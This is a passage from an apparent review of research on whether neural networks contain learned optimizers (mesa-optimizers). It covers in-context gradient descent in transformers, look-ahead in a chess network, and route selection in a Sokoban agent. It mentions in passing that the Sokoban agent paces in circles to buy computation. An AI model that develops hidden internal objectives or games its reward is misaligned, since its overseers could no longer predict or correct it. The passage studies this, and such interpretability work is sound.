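A stronger objection is that the network does not represent an objective at all. A program that can differentiate any function it is given differs from one that computes a single fixed function, which happens to be the derivative of something. On this view, the trained layers implement gradient descent on squared error as one fixed operation, and they have no stored objective that could be changed to make them minimize absolute error instead. If a system counted as an optimizer whenever its behaviour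 matched a step on some loss, every program would be one, since a suitable loss can always be invented.

Defenders of the label can reply that there is no obvious threshold at which a network counts as redirectable. Suppose a network switched between three losses depending on the prompt, or contained a single number that changed the loss when an experimenter edited it. Either seems closer to an optimizer than the trained layer does. The objection also risks excluding routines that most people would call optimizers. For example, a programmer who writes a regression routine often codes the formula for the gradient directly and never computes the loss.

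A network with one linear layer fails the first condition of the strict definition because it produces one prediction and represents no alternative. A deeper network comes closer. In the table of the worked example, it holds a provisional prediction of 3 after the first layer, then replaces it with 4.5. But these are successive revisions of one answer, so the network never has two candidates to compare.

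Deeper networks arguably meet the second condition in part. In the construction, the residual stream after each layer contains the remaining error on every example, and this error determines the next correction. But the construction does not represent the sum of squared errors, which would rank one set of weights above another.

The trained networks fall short most clearly on the third condition, selection by score. Suppose the inputs and labels in the example were three times as large, (3, 6) and (6, 12). One step with the same learning rate gives *W* = 0.1 × (6·3 + 12·6) = 9, when the right value is still 2. The loss rises from 45 to about 551, but the layer has no mechanism for detecting the increase or rejecting the step. When the researchers widened the range of inputs, the trained layers failed in the same way as gradient descent. Gradient descent can overshoot in ordinary training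 too, so this failure alone does not disqualify a procedure as an optimizer. But ordinary training has a stored set of weights, and engineers can change the loss and run as many steps as they want. The small transformers make a fixed number of corrections, whose form and size the base optimizer set beforehand.

These transformers therefore clearly contain learned learning algorithms, but they are at most borderline mesa-optimizers in the strict sense. MesaNet comes closer to meeting the third condition because its solver can use the remaining error to determine whether to continue, but its engineers built in that check.

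## Tests for gradient descent inside pretrained language models

The small transformers that learned gradient descent had trained only on regression problems. A model trained on ordinary text might still learn something similar, and in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made the strongest claim of this kind. They argued that a GPT model with worked examples in its prompt does something equivalent to fine-tuning during the forward pass. Fine-tuning normally trains a finished model further on new examples and changes its weights, but here the weights stay fixed.

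### The claim that GPT fine-tunes itself

The argument starts from the same link between gradient descent and linear attention as the regression construction. Training a linear layer adds Σ *e<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>*q*) to its output for a new input *q*, where *x<sub>i</sub>* is a training input and *e<sub>i</sub>* is an error signal that depends on how wrong the layer's output was. Dai and colleagues then reasoned in the opposite direction. They dropped the softmax from an attention head and separated the contribution of the examples from the rest:

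$$W_0 q+\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^{\top}q)=\Bigl(W_0+\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Bigr)q .$$

Here *W*<sub>0</sub> is the matrix the head would apply to the query *q* without any examples, and *k<sub>i</sub>* and *v<sub>i</sub>* are the keys and values of the example tokens. The sum looks like a weight update, so the researchers called the values "meta-gradients" and the model a "meta-optimizer".

The reversal leaves out the loss, which is what makes gradient descent an optimizer. In training, *e<sub>i</sub>* comes from a loss, and the update reduces that loss. A value vector is whatever the head's value matrix produces from a token, and nothing in the algebra requires it to be an error signal. The case that GPT fine-tunes itself therefore depends on the experiments.

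Dai and colleagues used two GPT models and six classification datasets, most of them about sentiment. They gave each model up to 32 examples in the prompt, then separately fine-tuned it on the same examples. To keep the two procedures close, they changed only the matrices that produce keys and values, and took one training step per example in the order of the prompt. They report these averages:

| Comparison between prompting and fine-tuning | 1.3 billion parameters | 2.7 billion parameters | Baseline |
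|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that prompting also made | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Cosine similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Cosine similarity of attention weights within the question | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the example tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random weights |

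The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, the smaller model was right 70.5% of the time with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in its prompt. A method that is right 93% of the time will correct most of the errors that any other method corrects, and here prompting corrected 91.8% of the errors that fine-tuning did. The measure also leaves out the many errors that only prompting corrected. If prompting and fine-tuning were the same process, the large gap in accuracy would need an explanation.

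Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. At 0.2, the shared direction accounts for only 4% of a vector's squared length. That is far more than chance would produce in a space with so many dimensions, but random changes are a poor baseline because they usually make a model worse, while prompting and fine-tuning both make it better. Any two methods that get a model to answer "positive" or "negative" would probably change its activations in somewhat similar ways.

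Dai and colleagues also list properties that in-context learning and finetuning share, such as using the same examples in the same order and affecting only keys and values. Critics pointed out that the researchers had set up the comparison so that these properties would match.

As further support, Dai and colleagues designed a form of attention modeled on momentum, a technique that speeds up gradient descent by averaging recent gradients. Their version adds a running average of past values to the attention output. In a model with 350 million parameters, it raised average accuracy on six few-shot tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the researchers note that it also strengthens the influence of recent tokens, which earlier work had found useful in language models. The change could therefore improve accuracy whether or not attention performs gradient descent.

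### A comparison with untrained models

A model with random weights cannot learn in context, so any resemblance it shows between prompting and fine-tuning can't come from a learned optimizer. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, used such models as a baseline. They repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT model, using corrected versions of two of the measures:

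| Cosine similarity of the changes | SST-2 | SST-5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, trained model | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Attention output, untrained model | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Attention weights, trained model | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention weights, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

On attention output, the untrained model matched or beat the trained one on four of the five datasets. On attention weights, the trained model scored much higher on SST-5 and somewhat higher on SST-2 and Subj. Deutch and colleagues write that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones, which is fair for attention output but too strong for attention weights. Pretraining seems to make prompting and fine-tuning more alike in how they change the model's attention weights.

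Deutch and colleagues also corrected the first measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled each attention output to unit length before computing how it changed, and Deutch and colleagues show that this makes unrelated changes look similar. Suppose two unrelated random vectors are each added to an original output *z*, and that each is √3 times as long as *z* and at right angles to *z* and to the other. Both new outputs are twice as long as *z*, so scaling them to the length of *z* halves the *z* they contain. Both changes include this same loss, which gives them a cosine similarity of exactly 1/4. That is higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. Without the scaling, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

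Deutch and colleagues also found a structural obstacle to the claim. Gradient descent measures the error at the model's output and passes it backwards, so the update to layer 5 depends on layers 6 and above. In a forward pass, layer 5 finishes before layer 6 begins, so it cannot use a gradient that depends on later layers.

A forward pass could more plausibly imitate a local form of learning, so Deutch and colleagues tested one in which each layer predicts the next token and learns only from the error of its own prediction. The average similarity to prompting rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention output and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention weights, but these values are still low. This variant also made much larger updates than ordinary fine-tuning, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the larger updates caused the rise.

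They also separate two claims about "gradient descent". Dai and colleagues claim that a model with more than a billion parameters in effect trains itself. Von Oswald and colleagues claim only that a transformer can fit a small linear model to the examples in its prompt. The later layers aren't an obstacle to this, because a single attention layer can compute that small model's gradient. Evidence that GPT doesn't fine-tune itself therefore leaves open whether it fits some simpler model internally.

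### What can exist and what pretraining produces

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two hypotheses:

1. For any transformer that results from pretraining, and any well-defined task, in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent on the whole model or a part of it.
2. For a given task, there are some transformer weights for which this is true.

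The regression experiments support the second hypothesis, about what transformers can do. They provide little evidence for the first, because natural text lacks the steady supply of matched inputs and labels in the experiments' training data.

The first hypothesis is universal, so a single counterexample refutes it, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too strong. But a counterexample doesn't rule out that some ordinary language models run gradient descent on some tasks, which would still matter a great deal for the question of mesa-optimization.

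Shen and colleagues first tested whether real models resemble the theoretical constructions by looking at their weights. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, the key and query matrices contain a few ones and are otherwise all zeros. At the size of LLaMA-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, more than 99.99% of the entries in these matrices would be zero, as would about 75% of the entries in the value matrix. The researchers found that far fewer of LLaMA's actual weights were close to zero.

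This is weak evidence, because the number of zeros depends on the coordinates in which a network stores its information. The two matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

do the same job in coordinate systems that differ by a rotation of 45 degrees. Each keeps the part of a vector that lies along one direction and deletes the rest. The first is three-quarters zeros, and the second has none. In the regression experiments, the researchers chose the coordinates when they wrote each input and label into separate slots. A language model learns its own coordinates, so there is no reason to expect neat zeros even if it computes the same thing.

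The same problem weakens another of their arguments. Between 310,000 and 380,000 steps of training, GPT-J's weights kept changing, but its few-shot accuracy hardly did. Shen and colleagues correctly infer that in-context learning doesn't depend on one particular set of weights, but these different sets of weights could all implement the same algorithm.

Their objection to a scaling factor in the construction is better. The factor contains 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of examples, and the construction doesn't explain how fixed weights could adjust to prompts of different lengths. Softmax attention may provide similar scaling, since the attention weights always sum to one, but the original construction doesn't use softmax.

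### Whether the order of the examples rules out gradient descent

Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples before each step, so their order doesn't affect the result. Language models often give different answers when the examples in a prompt change order. Shen and colleagues used this difference to prove that in-context learning in these models is not equivalent to full-batch descent. If the two always gave the same output, reordering the examples would change both outputs by the same amount, but that amount is zero for full-batch descent and not for language models. The proof also applies to descent on part of the model.

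They also measured the effect of example order. They gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from AGNews, a dataset of news topics, in ten random orders, and added up how much the probability of each token in the vocabulary varied across the orders. They did the same after fine-tuning the model on the eight examples with gradient descent and two common variants, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than any of the three fine-tuning methods. The same pattern appeared in GPT-J and Qwen-7B.

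The proof is valid, but it excludes only optimizers that treat all the examples alike. SGD can update the weights after each example, so the order of the examples can change the result. For example, suppose a model predicts *w*<sub>1</sub>*a* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*b* from two numbers *a* and *b*, with both weights starting at zero and a learning rate of 0.5. One example has inputs (1, 0) and label 1, and the other has inputs (1, 1) and label 3. One pass in that order gives the weights (1.75, 1.25), while the opposite order gives (1.25, 1.5). For the new input (0, 1), the predictions are 1.25 and 1.5, respectively.

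Further passes bring both orders closer to the weights (1, 2), which fit both examples exactly, and the difference disappears. Shen and colleagues trained for 200 passes over the eight examples, measuring every 20 passes, and found that the fine-tuned models became less sensitive to order as training went on. A language model reads its prompt once, so a single pass would have been the fairer comparison. Dai and colleagues had used a single pass in the order of the prompt, and Deutch and colleagues reply that this easily avoids the objection.

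Shen and colleagues discuss order-dependent optimizers, noting that another published construction processes examples one at a time. They conclude from their measurements that SGD and Adam are unlikely to be equivalent to in-context learning either. The measurements make this plausible for long training at the learning rates tested, but they don't cover one-pass learning or an optimizer that gradually forgets old examples, as MesaNet's solver can.

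In a standard language model, the result of almost any multi-step algorithm would depend on the order of the examples in the prompt. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the first example never receives information from the eighth. If the model were running gradient descent over several layers, the errors it computed internally for early examples would be based on less data than those for later ones.

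The argument also counts against the main rival theory, Bayesian inference, because an ideal Bayesian reasoner who treats the examples as independent samples of one task would ignore their order too. Order sensitivity is therefore evidence that in-context learning is not an exact version of either procedure, but it doesn't favour one over the other as an approximation.

### Different predictions from the same examples

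Prompting and fine-tuning can reach similar accuracy while making different predictions, so Shen and colleagues also compared the ten next tokens that each method made most probable. They gave LLaMA-7B one, two, four or eight examples from each of four datasets, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. The top-ten lists from prompting and fine-tuning consistently overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. The gap was similar across models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters.

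This is good evidence that in-context learning doesn't reproduce the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, but the comparison has a serious weakness as a test of whether two procedures use the same algorithm. Shen and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with each other, for example one at a learning rate of 0.0001 after 20 passes and one at 0.00001 after 200. Except early in training, most pairs had little overlap, even though all the models had learned by gradient descent. Low overlap therefore can't prove that two procedures use different algorithms.

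The accuracy results are more informative. Prompting generally did better than fine-tuning on the same few examples and improved faster as their number grew. Between eight and 512 examples, fine-tuning accuracy rose from 42% to 69% on AGNews and from 49% to 75% on SST-2. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model uses the examples to recognize the task and then relies on what it learned in pretraining. Function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, fit this explanation well.

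The researchers also tried to test for descent on a small internal model. They could not search every subset of LLaMA's weights, so they followed hints in the theoretical work and fine-tuned only the value matrix of one layer, either in the middle of the network or near the end. The results didn't match prompting either. But they still adjusted that matrix to reduce the error of the whole language model, whereas the theory proposes descent on the simple error of a small linear model inside it. So they did not test the proposed optimizer, and nobody knows where in LLaMA it would be.

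### Context as an implicit weight update

A newer result appears to provide the weight updates that earlier researchers had looked for. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is exactly equal to a change in the weights of its MLP. Let *A*(*x*) be the output of the attention layer for a token *x* alone, let *A*(*C*, *x*) be its output when the context *C* comes first, and let *W* be the first weight matrix of the MLP. The change is

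$$\Delta W=\frac{W\bigl(A(C,x)-A(x)\bigr)A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^{2}} .$$

To check this, one multiplies the new weights by *A*(*x*). The factor *A*(*x*)<sup>⊤</sup>*A*(*x*) cancels the denominator, and the result is

$$(W+\Delta W)A(x)=WA(x)+W\bigl(A(C,x)-A(x)\bigr)=WA(C,x).$$

The MLP thus receives the same signal as it would with the context present. Suppose *A*(*x*) = (2, 0), *A*(*C*, *x*) = (2, 1), and the rows of *W* are (1, 3) and (0, 1). With the context, *W* turns (2, 1) into (5, 1). The formula gives a Δ*W* with rows (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 0), so without the context, *W* + Δ*W* turns (2, 0) into (5, 1) as well. Dherin and colleagues extend the result to stacks of blocks with residual connections, where each block also needs a change to one bias term.

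The formula requires only that *A*(*x*) is not zero. It holds for any prompt, including one with no examples, and for any weights. Dherin and colleagues write that this includes weights at initialization, before any training. The formula also holds if something other than attention, such as a recurrent network, processes the context.

For this reason the formula cannot show that training produced an optimizer. It holds for every network, including one that has learned nothing, one that only copies, and one that runs gradient descent, so it cannot distinguish between them. Dherin and colleagues offer a mathematical equivalence, and they are clear that the model never computes the update.

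The update also depends on the input *x*. If the prompt lists countries and their capitals, the equivalent weight change for "Kenya" differs from the one for "Japan", even though the examples are the same. Ordinary training, by contrast, produces one set of new weights that is used for all later inputs.

Dherin and colleagues then write the updates as a form of gradient descent. As the context grows one token at a time, the equivalent weights move through a sequence *W*<sub>0</sub>, *W*<sub>1</sub>, *W*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and each move is a gradient step on a suitable loss. They point out that this follows from algebra alone, because any sequence of additions can be written this way. For example, if a bank balance *B* goes from 100 to 130 and then to 90, the first change is a gradient step of size 1 on the loss −30*B*, and the second is a step of the same size on the loss 40*B*. This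 description is correct, but it requires choosing a new loss after seeing each transaction.

Two of their experiments are more informative because the results could have been different. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as the updates from explicit fine-tuning and reduced the error at a similar rate. In a one-layer transformer with similar training, the researchers combined the separate updates for up to 100 queries into a single weight change. With enough queries, this change also worked well on new queries. A context that acts like one fixed weight change is closer to what people normally mean by learning. But both experiments again used small networks trained on regression, where gradient descent was already a good explanation.

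### Describing an optimizer and implementing one

A network implements gradient descent only if its internal computation meets certain requirements. Some part of the network must represent the current errors on the examples or the current fit, the loss must stay the same from one prompt to the next, and each step must use the result of the previous one. Describing a network as an optimizer is a weaker claim, because an observer who can choose the loss freely can describe almost any network that way.

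Researchers can test whether a pretrained language model runs gradient descent by intervening on its activations. Suppose a prompt gives several examples of a numerical rule, and a probe finds activations that seem to hold the remaining error on each one. Researchers could then use activation patching to increase the error on one example. If the model were running gradient descent on a linear fit, its answer for a new input should change in proportion to the dot product of that input and the patched example's input. If the examples only help the model recognize a familiar task, there is no reason to expect this change. The same test should fail on an untrained network.

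Neither Dai and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues ran such an experiment. They compared the results of prompting with the results of fine-tuning, which is a better way to show that two processes differ than to identify the process inside the model. Their evidence, together with the untrained baseline, makes it unlikely that pretrained models literally fine-tune their own weights, but it is much less informative about whether they fit a small model to the examples.

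### Learning from scores in the prompt

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, extend the idea from labelled examples to rewards. They show a model its earlier attempts at a task, each with a score, and ask for a better one. They compare this with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes outputs more likely in proportion to their reward, usually after subtracting the average reward.

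They prove that a linear attention layer can perform a similar calculation. If its keys contain only the scores and its values contain only the attempts, it changes the model's internal state *h* to

$$h'=h+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_i\,y_i ,$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the score of attempt *i*, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the vector that represents it, and η acts as a learning rate. The match with REINFORCE is exact only in a simplified model with one linear attention layer and a trivial output step, and only after subtracting the average score. With scores of 61 and 78, subtracting the average of 69.5 leaves −8.5 and 8.5, so the state moves away from the first attempt and towards the second. The raw scores would pull it towards both.

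Kaneko and Baldwin call their proof an existence result and do not claim that pretrained models use these weights. Outside the simplified case, they describe the relationship as a structural analogy. They also prove an upper limit on how far one such step can shift the model's output probabilities, but say this limit doesn't show that the model optimizes a reward or that repeated rounds must improve the score.

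The researchers tested five open language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using eight scored attempts per prompt. Attempts with higher scores gained more probability, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.74, and shuffling the scores reduced these correlations to about zero. Attention to an attempt also increased with its score. The cosine similarity between the changes in probability and those from one real REINFORCE step exceeded 0.45 for every model and task.

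The main difficulty is that the prompts listed the attempts from the lowest score to the highest, so the best attempt was also the most recent. A model that attends more to recent text would show some of the same correlations. Shuffling the scores would remove the correlations even in such a model, if the attempts stayed in place. Position can't be the whole explanation, because the scores also influence the output. Prompts with numerical scores gave much higher correlations than prompts without scores, and erasing the model's internal representations of the scores weakened the effect, most of all in the later layers.

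Even so, a model could produce these results by reading the scores and imitating the best attempts, as the prompt more or less tells it to do. REINFORCE also favours the best attempts, so it would tend to change probabilities in much the same way as imitation. The rank correlations cannot distinguish the two explanations because they use only the order of the scores. A more informative experiment would keep the order of the attempts and widen the gaps between their scores. Under REINFORCE, doubling every gap would double the size of the step, while a model that only imitates the best attempts need not change its answer.

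## Internal look-ahead in chess and Sokoban networks

None of the experiments on language models described so far tested whether a model compares several options and selects the best. Researchers who study game-playing networks have come closer. They found representations of future moves inside two networks and showed that altering those representations changed how the networks played.

Their results require a distinction between look-ahead and search. A network looks ahead if it represents where at least one sequence of moves leads and uses this to choose its next move. It searches if it represents several sequences, evaluates them and selects the best. A chess player who checks that a sacrifice leads to mate is looking ahead, and one who also compares the sacrifice with two quieter plans is searching. The strict definition of a mesa-optimizer requires search.

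### A chess network that uses a later move

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program that explores lines of play. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that assigns a probability to every legal move in a single forward pass. A slightly smaller network of the same family, playing without the search program, reached ratings above 2,600 on the website Lichess, far above most amateurs. The developers had trained the network to predict the results of searches that used an earlier version of it, so its training probably favoured any internal computation that approximates search.

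The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, with its own vector in the residual stream. Jenner and colleagues guessed that information about a future move would be stored at the squares involved in that move.

To test this, they needed positions that are hard to judge at a glance. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the winning side's moves at least 50% probability and a much weaker network gave none of them more than 10%. The opponent's reply also had to be easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each side's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third move.

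For activation patching, they altered each position slightly, for example by removing a pawn, so that Leela no longer favoured the winning move but the weak network's output hardly changed. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original run, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving out the first move's landing square and the altered square, patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

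One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, carries information from the third move back to the first. In the example, it carries information from h4 to g6. Setting the single attention weight for this connection to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the movement of a particular piece, so a "rook head" at h4 attends along that square's row and column. In puzzles with more than three moves, Jenner and colleagues blocked the relevant piece's heads from reading the third move's landing square at every square except the one the piece came from. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect, so the network seems to use the matching heads to compute what the piece could do from its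 new square.

The researchers also trained a simple probe to find the third move's destination square, given the first move's. It was 92% accurate after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. The probe can be this accurate only because the selected puzzles have nearly forced continuations that Leela finds.

Together, these experiments are good evidence of look-ahead in positions where the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. Such positions make up 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles.

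### Does the chess network compare lines?

Jenner and colleagues examined one line of play per position and did not test whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz (2025) studied that question in the same network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He first found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though a probe could decode the seventh only poorly. He then selected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half.

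In these puzzles, patching the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the *other* line more likely. Leela therefore represents parts of two lines in the same forward pass. This partly meets the first condition of the strict definition, that a network represents several candidates.

The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one, so lowering one move's score raises the probabilities of the others even if nothing inside the network compares the lines. Suppose lines A and B have equal scores, and a patch lowers B's score by 1. The probability of A rises from 50% to 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−1</sup>) ≈ 73%, even if the network computed the two scores separately. Cruz found that, for one common type of puzzle, the head in layer 12 carries information along each line independently. The result could come from look-ahead along two lines followed by an ordinary output step.

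Cruz also could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. A network might have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 often goes with a rook on h4, and h4 would then be important even if the network never computed the consequences of the sacrifice. He found that the head responds to the same arrangement of landing squares whether it occurs in moves 1 to 3 or moves 3 to 5. This is evidence against memorization of particular combinations, but a general pattern detector would respond the same way.

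The second condition requires a value signal. Leela's obvious candidate is its value head, a separate output that predicts the result of the game from a given position. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, provide evidence that the network's choice of move does not reliably follow this value. After each layer, they read off the move the network would choose if it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output.

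The researchers called these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them, using nearly the same criteria as the earlier study, except that Leela got the first move wrong. If someone played the correct first move for it, Leela continued correctly. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, ablation and probing experiments and found much the same signs of look-ahead as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects.

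The final layers tended to replace sacrifices and other forcing moves with quieter ones. When the researchers steered the network's activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. A preference for safe play therefore seems to override the result of the look-ahead. The training objective would not have rewarded this mistake, because when the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training data, it put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move on average.

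In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the correct move above the position after Leela's choice. But the researchers obtained these ratings by making each move on the board and running the network again, so the ratings don't show that the network has both values available during the original forward pass. If it has them, it doesn't use them to choose its move in these puzzles.

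Leela therefore looks ahead, in some positions along more than one line, but nobody has identified an internal score that it uses to choose among those lines. All the causal experiments studied one network. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) introduces a method for tracing the steps from any position to the chosen move through an entire Leela network. This method may eventually show whether the network contains a score for choosing among lines.

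### A Sokoban network whose plans researchers can change

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned Sokoban from rewards alone, without being given a model of the rules or a planning procedure. The network is recurrent, meaning it keeps an internal state from one move to the next, and it runs its three layers three times before each move. The state is a grid that matches the board.

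Bush and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict, for each square, the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off it. Another probe predicted the agent's own movements. Both were far more accurate when trained on the network's internal state than on the raw board. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, often before the agent had moved.

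To test whether the network uses these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Change to the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
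| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The plans also improve with time. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate. In some levels the network first represented a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues took this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans, but they supported this claim with examples rather than a measurement.

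*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) examined a network of the same design on harder, standard levels. A probe correctly predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Six extra thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. In the levels the network solved only with this extra time, it would otherwise have pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

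The network had also learned to gain computation time during normal play by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster during these detours than at other times. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early detours.

### From no sign of search to a selection mechanism

None of this shows that the networks search, because a network could keep revising a single plan. Taufeeque and colleagues drew this distinction in 2024 and reported, with low confidence, that their network does not search. They saw it change its plans but did not find two plans represented at the same time, and a probe for the value of each plan failed.

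A year later, most of the same team reached a different conclusion about the same network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), after inspecting its internal state directly instead of relying on probes. The state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board, and 59 of them encode routes. A high number in a "right" channel at a given square means that a box there will go right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels carried over from earlier steps, the success rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did this to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to a random 37 of the route channels.

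Because the plan is stored so simply, the researchers could read from the weights how the network builds it:

1. The network marks the first squares of possible routes next to boxes and targets.
2. Further weights extend these routes square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it, so that another route can take its place.
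4. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

A simplified example shows how the last step turns a small lead into a decision. Suppose two routes have strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, and the network repeatedly subtracts half of the other route's strength from each and doubles the result. The strengths become 0.7 and 0.4, then 1.0 and 0.1, and then the weaker route drops to zero. In a level with two equally good routes, the researchers saw both appear before the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

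This is direct evidence that the network represents several candidates and selects among them, which the 2024 study had not found. The earlier probe may have missed the value signal because the network doesn't store one separately from the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that a route's strength also acts as its value, since targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network uses it to select a route.

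This value is rough. The strength of a route doesn't reflect its length, even though the training reward included a penalty of 0.1 for every step. The network still tends to choose shorter routes because they connect sooner. If each end of a route grew by one square per round, a six-square route would be complete after three rounds and a ten-square route after five. By then, the shorter route could already have suppressed the longer one. The researchers used this timing to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

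Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that the Sokoban network is one. The case for calling it an optimizer is stronger than for the small transformers that learned gradient descent, because those transformers revise one answer and never choose between several. The Sokoban network represents alternative routes and gives them strengths that determine which one it follows. The researchers found the same mechanisms for building and selecting routes in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

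The network meets the strict definition in a modest form, with an objective close to the intended one. The second condition is the easiest to dispute, because the same numbers represent both what the network is going to do and how good that is. A sceptic could say that routes merely compete and that "value" is the observer's interpretation. The competition is also local, between directions at a single square, and the researchers did not identify a step at which the network scores a complete solution for all four boxes. But the strict definition doesn't require a separate store for the objective or a comparison of complete plans.

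### Why researchers could find these mechanisms

The games made the mechanisms much easier to find. Because the rules were fixed, researchers knew what a plan had to consist of, such as the direction in which each box leaves each square, and they could use recorded games to label the training data for probes. Both networks also had activations that matched the board square by square, so researchers knew where to look for a particular move. Researchers also knew the right answer, and Jenner and colleagues discarded puzzles that Leela failed because they could not have told which line it was following. In Sokoban, researchers could compare a plan with the agent's later moves and build levels with exactly two routes.

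Language rarely offers the structure that chess and Sokoban do. A sentence can continue acceptably in thousands of ways, no rule lists the possible plans, and a word the model has not yet written has no fixed location in the activations, as a board square does. Rhyming verse is a partial exception because the rhyme limits what a later word can be. However, *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that models can encode the coming rhyme at the line break without using the information from that position.

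## Planning ahead inside language models

To write a rhyming couplet, a model has to end the second line with a word that rhymes with the end of the first. It could ignore the rhyme until it reaches the last word and then look for one that fits, or it could choose the last word first and write a line that leads up to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, plans the rhyme in advance, though they had expected it to improvise.

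### The "rabbit" couplet

Individual neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers trained a substitute for Haiku's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates the MLPs' output using 30 million "features". Only a small fraction are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as a word or a rhyme sound. For a given prompt, they could trace which features strengthen which others. Because the substitute copies Haiku imperfectly, they checked their conclusions by changing the features' activity in Haiku itself.

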